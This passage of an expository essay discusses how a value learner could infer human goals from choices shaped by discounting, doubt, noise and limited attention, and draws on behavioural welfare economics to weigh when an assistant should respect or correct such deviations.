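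These amounts are more informative than the original choice. If noise is the cause, the clearer presentation raises the value of $130 from $43 to $65, so the person still takes the $100. They would switch only if the error variance fell below 15% of its original size. An experimenter who recorded only the choice would wrongly conclude that clarity made no difference.

Several causes can act together. If a guarantee the person believes lowers the amount from $300 to $180, the person was acting as if the promise had a 60% chance of lasting, and something else was reducing the value of the money to 56%. Multiplying the two gives the original one third. Some of the change might instead come from reduced noise, if the guarantee also made the payment easier to picture.

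### Slow growth looks like impatience

Outside the laboratory, rewards often grow while people wait, and the learner may lack information about how fast people expect them to grow. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that expecting slower growth has the same effect on behaviour as discounting faster.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each own a case of wine. Anna expects its price to rise by 20% a year at first, with the growth rate falling by about a tenth each year, and she discounts the future at 5% a year. By Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, her best time to sell is after 10 × ln(20/5), or about 13.9 years. Ben expects the same growth but discounts at 10%, so he sells after 6.9 years. Clara discounts at 5% but expects growth to start at only 10%, so she also sells after 6.9 years. A learner that assumed everyone shared Anna's expectations would infer that Clara was as impatient as Ben. Offering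 Clara and Ben a bond that pays a guaranteed 7% a year would distinguish them, because Clara would hold it and Ben would sell it.

Tannira and Bettencourt find the same ambiguity in retirement. They model four groups of workers with different levels of education, whose wages peak at different ages. All four groups discount by the same mortality curve, yet their best retirement ages range from 62 to 67, so the workers who retire latest would wrongly appear the most patient. Similarly, because food spoils, people should appear to discount it more steeply than money even if they discount both at the same rate.

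### More unknowns than choices

Economists and computer scientists have both worked on recovering goals from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields and describes a problem they share. An explanation of behaviour includes rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor, and choices alone don't determine all of these. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, their behaviour gives the learner ten choice frequencies, but the explanation has 20 rewards, 180 independent probabilities for the beliefs, and one discount factor.

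Economists often reduce the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If payers in the $130 example always deliver, a learner that makes this assumption rules out doubt before seeing any evidence, and so attributes the effects of mistaken doubt to taste. Researchers can sometimes assume the goal instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win. With that goal fixed, the researchers could infer what the players believed about their chances with each direction of serve.

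Even when a learner knows a person's beliefs and discount factor, different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a learner wrongly infers that a walker gains five points for taking the turn into a park and loses five for taking the path out. Ignoring discounting, the points cancel on every route, so the learner still predicts the walker's behaviour perfectly. If roadworks then redirect the turn straight to the walker's office, the walker no longer takes the path out, and the five-point gain is not cancelled. The learner therefore wrongly predicts that the walker will make a detour to take the turn.

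A learner can therefore be useful without finding the right rewards, as long as the environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also report proofs that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, and that watching experts with different planning horizons can determine both rewards and discount factors. These proofs rely on an assumption about how people choose.

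### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. If the person's behaviour is π, an explanation fits when

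p(R) = π

A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π satisfies this equation for every possible R. So a person who plays chess well could want to win, want to lose, or care only about the colour of the pieces. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of many possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that choosing by this measure favours absurd explanations. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just produces their behaviour. In another, the person earns a point for each action they actually take, none for any other, and always chooses the action with the most points. In a third, the person loses a point for each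 action they actually take, none for any other, and always chooses the action with the fewest points.

Suppose that the shortest program reproducing a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits must be about that long or longer, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. Each absurd explanation takes only those million bits and a few extra lines of code, so all of them are among the simplest explanations that fit. Reversing every reward in the correct explanation, and adding a planner that reverses them back, also gives an explanation of almost the same length. It describes someone with the opposite goals who pursues them in exactly the wrong way.

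Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they can't prove it, that the correct explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation had a one-character name. Their result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

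Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't identify what a person wants, because simulating a person who wants nothing takes no longer than simulating the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations, but not others that divide the behaviour between the two parts. If a learner can't exclude any goal, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

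People nevertheless infer each other's goals constantly, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, in addition to a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, and a value learner needs some too.

### Resource rationality as the missing assumption

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality could supply the assumptions a value learner needs about human error. A list of known biases would leave out undiscovered ones, and a learner that had to infer biases from scratch would face the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A resource-rational learner would instead expect the errors that come from using limited time, memory and attention well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this "may avoid" the problem, and their caution is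 justified.

The assumption does exclude some of the absurd explanations. Someone who always chose the worst action for their goals would be wasting effort, because choosing at random would be easier and give better results. Someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to spend an hour comparing mortgages.

Assuming that people are resource-rational doesn't rule out a person who wants to do exactly what they do. Such a person makes no mistakes, so limited resources have nothing to explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted learner can't rule out that they valued only that exact sequence of purchases. They add that resource rationality makes some goals less plausible, because people are unlikely to have goals that would take them too long to evaluate. But a reward for doing whatever one does is quick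 to evaluate, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about running time shows.

The learner therefore also needs an assumption about goals, for example that they are much simpler than the behaviour they produce. Alone, this assumption would favour the explanation that the person wants nothing. Combined with resource rationality, it excludes all three absurd explanations, at least for people who put effort into their decisions, but neither paper shows that the two assumptions together are enough to find the right goals.

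Many sensible explanations also remain possible. Taste, doubt and noise can each make $100 the best available choice, so resource rationality gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations over the others. How hard people think is also ambiguous. In the earlier example of mental sampling, seeing someone take three samples reveals only roughly how hard each sample is for them relative to the value of a correct choice. They may care a little about the decision and find thinking easy, or care ten times as much and find thinking ten times as hard. A learner needs to distinguish these cases to decide how much help to offer.

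Beliefs add further possible explanations for a choice. A woman stays on a $40 phone plan when a $30 plan with the same service is available. She may prefer her current company, or she may not know about the other plan. Or switching might take two hours and save $120 over a year, which isn't worthwhile if she values her time at more than $60 an hour. This last explanation becomes doubtful if she regularly works overtime for $20 an hour, but only if the learner assumes that an hour is worth about the same to her in both kinds of choice.

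Armstrong and Mindermann thought that resource rationality might provide useful assumptions about human planning but would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that explaining a bias as optimal for some ancestral environment wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A learner could avoid this objection by using resource rationality only to model how people think, without assuming what their goals are, but it would then have to infer more from the same choices.

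### Inferring what a person overlooked

Researchers have built learners that assume a specific bias or limit and infer it along with the person's goals since at least 2015, when Evans and colleagues did so for hyperbolic discounting. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to details that people overlook. It starts from value-guided construal, a theory that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2022. According to this theory, people plan with a simplified picture of a problem, called a construal, and leave out details that don't seem worth the attention.

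In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows the whole map concludes that she likes the restaurant better. Rane and colleagues' learner instead considers combinations of a reward function R and a simplified map T̃, and updates on her route ζ by Bayes' rule:

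P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

One test used three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks in the way had notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so it found a route to pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. A learner that modelled only rewards was confident that the walker preferred yellow. A learner that also modelled construals, meaning which details of the maze the walker took into account, correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

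A simplified calculation that uses only the destinations shows why. Suppose a walker who thinks both goals are reachable goes to the preferred one 95% of the time, and a walker who thinks only one is reachable always goes to that one. A learner that assumes the walker sees every notch puts the probability that the walker prefers yellow at 95%. If the learner instead starts with a 50% chance that the walker overlooks the notches, it puts the probability that the walker prefers pink at 91%. With a starting chance of 1%, that probability falls to 21%. The learner's conclusion about the walker's goals depends heavily on what it assumes about human attention, unless the route shows what the walker noticed.

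Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same routes. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and at least 98% identified the preferred goal in each of the other three cases. People's judgments correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that modelled construals and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only learner. Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the difference is weak evidence. The hardest case is more informative, because the two learners gave opposite answers and most people agreed with the one that modelled construals.

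However, participants learned from the instructions that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need assumptions like these. The experiment shows that people can use them, but not that they would arrive at them unaided. Rane and colleagues gave their learner similar help by telling it which detail a walker might miss. They acknowledge that real settings contain countless such details and that a hand-written list would not be enough.

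### Inferring how far a person thought ahead

Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas modelled a different limit in 2024, assuming that people plan step by step and stop when they reach a computation budget. Their learner infers both the goal and this budget, such as the number of moves a person looks ahead. They applied it to routes through mazes, people's descriptions in a communication task, and human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models did, and the budgets it inferred were related to players' skill and task difficulty.

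In chess, a limited planning budget leads to different mistakes than random noise does. Suppose a player takes a pawn and loses their queen three moves later. In the Boltzmann model, a mistake is less likely the more the player loses by it, no matter how many moves later the loss comes. But a player who looks only two moves ahead will fall for the trap when the loss is three moves away and avoid it when the loss is two moves away, although the queen is worth the same in both cases. A learner that saw both kinds of position could therefore tell a limited planning budget from random noise.

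Chess also makes the inference easier because everyone knows the goal. When the goal is unknown, a person who takes a small nearby reward and misses a larger one further away may have stopped planning early or may not want the larger one. A learner can tell these explanations apart if it also sees the person in places where the larger reward is only a step or two away, provided that the person's goal and planning budget stay the same. Planning budgets probably change with the stakes, since a resource-rational person would plan further ahead when more depended on it.

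### Mistakes from costly information

People may also choose badly because finding out which option is better takes attention. Economists call the theory of how much to find out rational inattention. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who assumed that people choose how much information to get and that its cost depends on how far it reduces their uncertainty. The probability of choosing option a is then

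P(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(v(a)/λ)

where v(a) is the option's value, λ is the cost of a unit of information and p₀(a) is how often the person chooses a across all occasions. If the options seem equally good before the person looks into them, the p₀ terms cancel and this becomes the Boltzmann model, with β = 1/λ.

A Boltzmann curve can therefore also have several explanations. Suppose someone orders coffee on 73% of days and tea on 27%. In the models that economists usually fit, the person knows something that the observer doesn't, such as how well they slept, and always orders the drink they want that day. If gathering information takes effort, they may instead order tea because they haven't worked out that coffee would suit them better. Serving coffee every day would be a mistake on 27% of days in the first case and an improvement in the second.

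Rational inattention also predicts systematic mistakes. Someone who chooses coffee 90% of the time leans towards it before looking at the menu. On days when tea is better by one unit and λ is 1, they still order coffee 77% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that saw only their choices on those days would infer that coffee was better by 1.2 units.

Estimating values and information costs together is difficult because the formula contains only their ratio. An experimenter can solve this by setting the value first. Suppose a person earns $2 for finding the better of two options, each equally likely to be better, and succeeds 73% of the time. Those odds imply that the information cost λ is $2. If the same person chooses one of two similar household products 88% of the time, the learner can infer that the difference is worth $4 to them, as long as the information is as hard to get in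 the shop as in the experiment.

Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean devised a test in 2015 of whether people gather information sensibly, without assuming a particular formula for its cost. The test needs data on which option was better on each occasion, as well as which one the person chose. A sensible person could never gain by replacing every choice of one option with another, or by swapping the attention they gave to different problems. People can fail this test, so it does more than fit a cost to whatever they did.

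Rawat and Rust point out that Matějka and McKay's result covers a single decision. A person making a series of decisions learns from each one, so the model has to track their changing beliefs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) provides a general notation for such models, which can include limits on memory and a discount rate that changes over time. The paper leaves methods for fitting the models to data for later work.

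### What else a learner should observe

Asking people what they believe is the simplest way to separate doubt from taste. Under the hazard explanation, the person who takes the $100 should say that the $130 has about a one in three chance of arriving. If they say 90%, its expected value is $117, and doubt alone can't explain the choice. People's stated probabilities are noisy, so the learner should treat the answer as imperfect evidence of what they believe.

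Response times can help a learner tell whether someone chooses consistently because of a strong preference or because of careful deliberation. In a standard psychological model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which is higher when the person is more careful. The choice frequencies depend on the strength of the preference multiplied by the threshold. Doubling the strength and halving the threshold leaves the frequencies unchanged but cuts the average decision time to a quarter. If two people both chose coffee on 73% of days, the quicker one would have the stronger preference. In practice, the learner would also have to allow for time spent reading, hesitating over an unfamiliar menu or doing something else.

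Information about what people look at while deciding can help a value learner identify what they want when their choices alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that would lose only if he held one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he will win. If her decision procedure uses only the cards, she wants the money, and if it uses only Bob's behaviour, she wants to lose. With a human player, an observer would still have to establish what her glances and brain activity meant.

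The learner can test each explanation by varying the constraints, for example by guaranteeing a payment, allowing more time or providing free information. If the person who orders tea on 27% of days still does so after free advice about which drink will suit them, difficulty getting information becomes a less likely cause. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the enlarged set of observations, because a sufficiently strange planner could respond to a deadline or a guarantee in any way. The experiments help only if the learner assumes that a deadline changes how much people think but not their goals. This assumption is usually reasonable, although some people enjoy working under time pressure.

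Choices after reflection are the most direct evidence about which preferences a person would stand by, but they depend on how the reflection happens. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research showing that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. A learner could allow for this by giving people the arguments for the $100 and for the $130 in random order. If most of them settled on the $130 whichever order they saw, taste would be a poor explanation of their first choice. If they tended to agree with whichever argument came last, their answers would show more about how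 argument order persuades them than about what they want.

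## Does a rational explanation mean that a deviation should be respected?

Even after a value learner has found out why someone takes $100 now over $130 in ten days, it has to decide whether to respect this deviation or correct it. Respecting it means treating it as part of what the person wants, while correcting it means acting on the preference they would have without it. Economists face the same decision in behavioural welfare economics, when they measure how a policy affects people who choose inconsistently. Showing that a choice was the best available under some constraint doesn't settle whether to respect it, because the person might be better off without the constraint.

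### The case for correcting

A person's limits are separate from their goals. Someone without their glasses may read a bus timetable as well as their eyes allow and still get the time wrong. They want to catch the bus, so a friend with better eyesight should tell them the right time. On this view, noisy signals and slow calculation are like poor eyesight. Lieder and Griffiths hold a person's limits fixed when they derive the best procedure, and say that researchers may need to redo the analysis if the limits change enough. So a proof that a shortcut is best for an unaided brain is no reason to keep using it once the person has help.

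*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the method that many behavioural economists have built on this idea. The economist works out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and measures the person's welfare by how well that preference is satisfied. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", apply it to decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

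Infante and colleagues reject the method, but they accept that some choices are plain mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. An economist can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less for the same thing.

### The case for respecting

Energy tariffs are an easy case because they can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's opinion. Most choices have no such ranking. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Receiving the mug first is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

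Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality go further and deny that people ought to be consistent at all. They judge a decision rule by how well it works where people use it. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014, *Introduction*), one of them, Nathan Berg, argues that no empirical evidence closely connects consistent choices with well-being. The usual defence of consistency is the money pump, in which a trader offers an inconsistent person a series of swaps that each look attractive but together leave them poorer. Infante and colleagues reply with the example of a woman who never exchanges anything she owns. Her behaviour fits no consistent ranking of goods, but a trader can't take money from her because she refuses every swap.

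This argument doesn't establish that people's own rules serve them well. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues also summarise Wade Hands, who finds little evidence that adopting simple heuristics gives people a lasting advantage. He adds that the evolutionary stories used to defend heuristics could equally defend standard rational choice. The ecological case for respecting a rule therefore depends on measuring how well that rule performs.

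Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend "inclusive rationality". Roughly, this means that people are rational if they pursue their own purposes within the limits of their minds and surroundings, even if their preferences are incomplete or inconsistent. They call the axiomatic standard that behavioural and traditional economists share "excessively narrow" (quoted in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, 2025). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory.

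Two deviations can cancel out, which is also a practical reason to leave them alone. Suppose a medical check costs $20 and has a 1% chance of preventing a $3,000 loss next year. Its expected benefit is $30, so it is worth having. A man who treats 1% as 3% and halves the value of anything a year away values the check at $45 and gets it. If an adviser corrects only his view of the probability, he values it at $15 and skips it.

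Robert Sugden argues for respecting people's choices whether or not they choose well. His "opportunity criterion" doesn't refer to any preferences behind those choices. Economists usually address their advice to an imaginary planner who looks after everyone's welfare, but Sugden would address citizens, with public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices sometimes depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's book, says that humility about other people's interests is a merit of traditional welfare economics, and an economist who purifies preferences gives up some of it.

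Sugden's criterion is a good reason not to take options away from people. It is less useful to an assistant asked to book a restaurant, because the assistant has to pick one, and keeping every restaurant available doesn't help it choose.

### Deciding by the source

Other economists would say that the answer depends on what caused the deviation. Douglas Bernheim (2016) separates direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. Both boxes are closed, and she wrongly remembers that the yellow one holds bananas. She likes bananas best and pears least, so she picks the yellow box. A helper should steer her to the red box, because her direct judgment about fruit is sound and only her indirect judgment about the boxes is wrong. Bernheim thinks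 that behavioural economics has cast doubt on some indirect judgments but on no direct ones.

Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis*, reports that researchers increasingly model people's welfare separately from the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Those forces include false beliefs, but also preferences that the researcher considers irrelevant to welfare. So even when researchers know the source of a deviation, they may still need to make a value judgment.

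Economists also disagree about how much psychology this approach needs. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to use as little as possible. An economist can first discard choices a person made while unable to attend to the information or process it properly. Roughly, the economist then ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the remaining choices conflict, the economist leaves the options unranked. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that trying to recover hidden objectives from incoherent choices faces serious conceptual difficulties.

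Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue against this "model-less" approach and for modelling how the person decides. In one of their models, a diner first chooses a type of cuisine and then picks the best restaurant of that type. Suppose a diner always chooses Mexican food because the Mexican restaurants have the brightest signs, and so never tries a Thai restaurant they would enjoy more. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the Mexican restaurant is better for the diner, because they never choose the Thai one when both are open. A two-stage model would show that the diner never compared the two restaurants.

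But the same record would fit a diner who just prefers Mexican food. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that several models can fit the same choices, and suggest using survey answers and physiological measurements to decide between them. If there were good evidence that the signs had distracted the diner, Bernheim and Rangel could also discard the affected choices, so the two approaches differ most when nobody knows what caused the choices. A value learner would still have to identify the cause under either approach.

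### Four cases

Suppose the source of the deviation is known. In the first case, someone takes $100 now over $130 in ten days because they correctly believe that the promise has a one in three chance of lasting that long. They want as much money as they can get, and the promise is worth only $43 on average. They would wait if the payment were guaranteed. A helper should take the $100, or buy a guarantee if one is available for less than $30. If it insisted on waiting because a patient person would wait, it would lose them $57 on average. The helper should respect the choice because it is correct, and should change it if new evidence makes the promise look safer.

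In the second case, the person has the same doubt but the payer always pays. They still want the money, and the doubt costs them $30. The doubt may be reasonable if other payers have let them down, so the choice can be rational even though a helper should correct it. The rational explanation only shows that the person isn't to blame. If possible, the helper should show them the payer's record and let them choose again.

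If the helper has to decide alone, it must allow for the chance that its own belief is false. Waiting is better on average only if the payment has at least a 77% chance of arriving. Suppose the helper thinks that either the payer always pays or the person is right that the payment has a one in three chance of arriving. It should then wait only if it is at least 65% sure that the payer always pays.

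In the third case, noise in reading a probability leads a person who wants only money to value a 10% chance of $25 at $3.40. Without the noise, they would bid no more than $2.50, so a helper bidding for them should stop there. But if the person values the gamble at $3.40 because they like long shots, the same limit deprives them of a gamble they would happily pay an extra 90 cents for.

In medicine, where the stakes are higher, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way for a doctor to decide for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor estimates how the patient weights probabilities and corrects the answers for that weighting. Suppose the patient once said that living with a chronic condition was exactly as good as an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. If full health is worth 1 and death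 0, the condition seems to be worth 0.80. But if the patient treats an 80% chance as though it were 70%, the corrected value is 0.70.

The only operation now available has a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of death. The doctor should operate if the correction is applied, but not otherwise. The patient would presumably have refused, since they found an 80% chance of success only just acceptable. They would want the operation if they had misjudged the odds, but not if they gave certainty extra weight because they dreaded the gamble.

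Infante and colleagues argue that nobody has shown such weighting to be an error. People may choose as if they held a false belief about a stated probability without holding one. Noisy coding could still produce an error, but the evidence that it accounts for most weighting is incomplete. A doctor needs evidence of noise in a patient's own answers when the operation might kill that patient. Bleichrodt and his coauthors would rather interview patients and let them reconsider inconsistent answers, and they offer the correction for when this is impossible.

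The fourth case is a shortcut that saves effort. Suppose the woman with the $40 phone plan knows about the cheaper one but values her time at $70 an hour, so she doesn't spend two hours switching. She would switch if it took no time, so a helper that can do the switching for her should do it. If it can only recommend switching, it should leave her alone, because she would spend $140 worth of time to save $120.

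### Who has to do the thinking?

The effort of thinking may not limit a machine that decides for someone, but it still limits a person who must carry out the machine's advice. This changes which procedure is best. In the earlier example of mental sampling, each sample requires effort worth 0.05 to the person. The last column applies if a machine can take the same samples without effort.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Net value if the person does it | Net value if the machine does it |
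|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Three samples | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.784 |
| Stop when two samples agree | 0.784 | 0.663 | 0.784 |
| Seven samples | 0.874 | 0.524 | 0.874 |

Taking seven samples is the best of these procedures for the machine and the worst for the person. An adviser would make the person worse off by telling them to think as thoroughly as the machine. The best advice is to stop when two samples agree. The adviser can still save the person the trouble of finding such a rule, as the computer did for the players on the simulated farm.

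Using the machine also takes effort, because the person has to explain the decision and may want to check the answer. In this example, the machine is not worth using if explaining and checking take more effort than about four samples. The machine may also have less information about what the person likes. If each of its samples favoured the better option only 55% of the time, the majority of seven samples would be right 61% of the time. The person would do better to take one sample of their own, even after subtracting the effort of taking it.

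More computing power doesn't help if the simple rule works well because data are scarce. A machine with data on only three bus journeys has the same trouble estimating the average as a passenger who has made three. Without more data or better prior knowledge, it may do best to use the simple rule too.

### Best for which goal?

People have little reason to care that a choice is optimal for a goal that isn't their own. Natural selection, for example, favours traits that leave more descendants. Suppose a rule weighted each future year by the number of children a person can still expect to have. A woman of 55 who followed it would spend all her savings at once, though she might live another 30 years and want money for all of them. Real selection is less crude, because older relatives help to raise children, but there is still no reason to expect it to weight those years as she would.

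Lieder and Griffiths describe how biologists reconciled the biases they found in foraging animals with the theory that evolution maximises fitness. The biologists accounted for limits on what the animals could process, and looked for decision mechanisms that do well across many environments. Their work can explain why a jay has a rule that brings in a lot of food over its lifetime. But a person who inherited a similar rule might already have plenty to eat and care more about something else. The rule would then serve them badly even if their environment matched the one it evolved in.

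Theories of the brain can have the same gap between the goal they assume and the person's own goal. Frydman and Jin's explanation of probability weighting depends on the brain maximising information, but a gambler wants to win money. Resource-rational analysis is meant to avoid this problem by using the person's own utility, though experimenters usually have to use points or money as a proxy for it.

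Traits that evolution gave people aren't always against their interests. Parents' love for their children also helps to pass on genes, and few parents would want it corrected. To decide whether to respect a deviation, a helper has to ask what the deviation does for the person now.

### Is there an inner rational agent?

The case for correcting deviations assumes that people have coherent preferences underneath them. Infante and colleagues call this the model of the inner rational agent. It treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a psychological shell that gives the chooser poor information and distorts its instructions. They object that behavioural economists offer a psychological explanation of the shell but not of the agent. Daniel Kahneman argued similarly in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

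They give the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but has complete information, unlimited attention and reasoning power, and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing as Joe does, and removing all of Joe's limits would reveal no stable preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a weightier choice of this kind, between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom.

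Reflection may create a preference instead of uncovering one. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed axioms for expected utility, found that his own choices violated them. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. After redescribing all four options as tickets in one lottery, he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues observe that he reversed the preference by consulting his feelings about a further choice, in which he again favoured the certain $500,000. They see no reason to think that this sequence of reflections led to the only correct answer.

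The critique is strong against corrections that take their answer from the benchmark, as the doctor's does. It is much weaker in the second of the four cases. Correcting the choice of someone with a false belief about a payer requires only that they prefer more money to less, not that they have a complete and consistent ranking of everything.

Hausman replied that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, goes on occasional sugar binges and regrets them straight afterwards. He argued that ordinary facts about her, namely her concern for her health, her regret and her knowledge of sugar, are enough to show that she would prefer fruit if she were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising, but they still thought his example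 relied on an inner agent.

One way to develop Hausman's reply is to define a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. This definition doesn't assume a hidden mental process. It works for the woman with the sugar binges, because giving up one intention makes the rest of her attitudes consistent, but not for the mug, because lowering the owner's valuation of $7.12 and raising the chooser's valuation of $3.12 seem to be equally small changes.

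Bernheim concedes more to the critics. He thinks people often have no overall preference until they need one, and that they then weigh their reasons in ways that depend on the context, so he accepts that some comparisons have no answer. If one person gave both prices for the mug, the economist would conclude only that it is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to them. An assistant could accept an offer of $8 for it and reject one of $2, but it would have to ask about an offer of $5.

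A learner would have trouble applying this approach literally, because people also make random mistakes. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row. In a long record of choices, almost every option would have lost to every other at least once, so the learner could rank almost nothing. To set the mistakes aside, it would again need some model of error.

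Infante and colleagues offer a more modest use for purification, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment has to assign every job seeker one home, even though some have two and others have none, but needn't claim that it is the person's true home. Similarly, a doctor could fit a consistent model to a patient's answers because the decision requires one, without claiming that the patient holds those preferences. If the patient then wakes up and objects, a doctor who believed the model had revealed the patient's true preferences might dismiss the objection as another error, whereas one who had only simplified the data should treat it as better evidence.

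### Effort, tastes and divided selves

Effort is hard to classify because it can be both a constraint and something people care about. Someone may find comparing mortgages so unpleasant that they would pay $50 to avoid it, even on an afternoon when they have nothing else to do. An adviser should count that $50 in full, because the unpleasantness is real whatever caused it. A machine that does the comparison spares them the unpleasantness as well as the time. But some people enjoy comparing wines or planning a holiday, and most parents wouldn't want a machine to name their baby, however well it predicted the name they would have picked. In these cases the effort is part of what people want, so removing it would be a loss.

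Adaptations can also turn into tastes. A woman who grew up among people who broke their promises may have learned to take what she could get immediately. Years later she lives among reliable people and believes their guarantees, but still prefers to spend her money today because she has come to enjoy living that way. The broken promises explain how she acquired the preference, but they are no longer her reason for it. Infante and colleagues make a related point about a two-year-old who wants more chocolate than is healthy. A parent may have good reason to limit the chocolate, but the child isn't mistaken to want it, because the pleasure is real.

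A helper could mistake the woman's taste for a habit that has outlived its purpose. The helper could better tell the two apart by explaining to her where the preference came from and letting her try the alternative for a while. If she keeps spending and stands by it, the helper should respect the preference, but if she is relieved to stop, it was probably a habit.

Conflict between earlier and later selves is harder, because the person stands by different choices at different times. Suppose someone with k = 0.2 per day can have $100 on day 30 or a larger sum on day 40. On day 0 they would wait for anything above $129, but on day 30 they would wait only for more than $300. A helper that acts only when both selves agree can take the $100 if the larger sum is below $129, and wait if it is above $300. Between those amounts, Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no ranking unless the helper has grounds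 for discarding one of the choices.

The helper may be able to decide which self to follow by looking at why the preference changed. If the person has learned something in the meantime, as the blackbird does when the berries fail to ripen early, the later self is better informed and the helper should follow it. If a smoker has tried to quit many times and regrets each cigarette, the helper has reason to side with the self who wants to quit. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two competing systems may suit such cases, but they doubt that it suits everyday inconsistencies.

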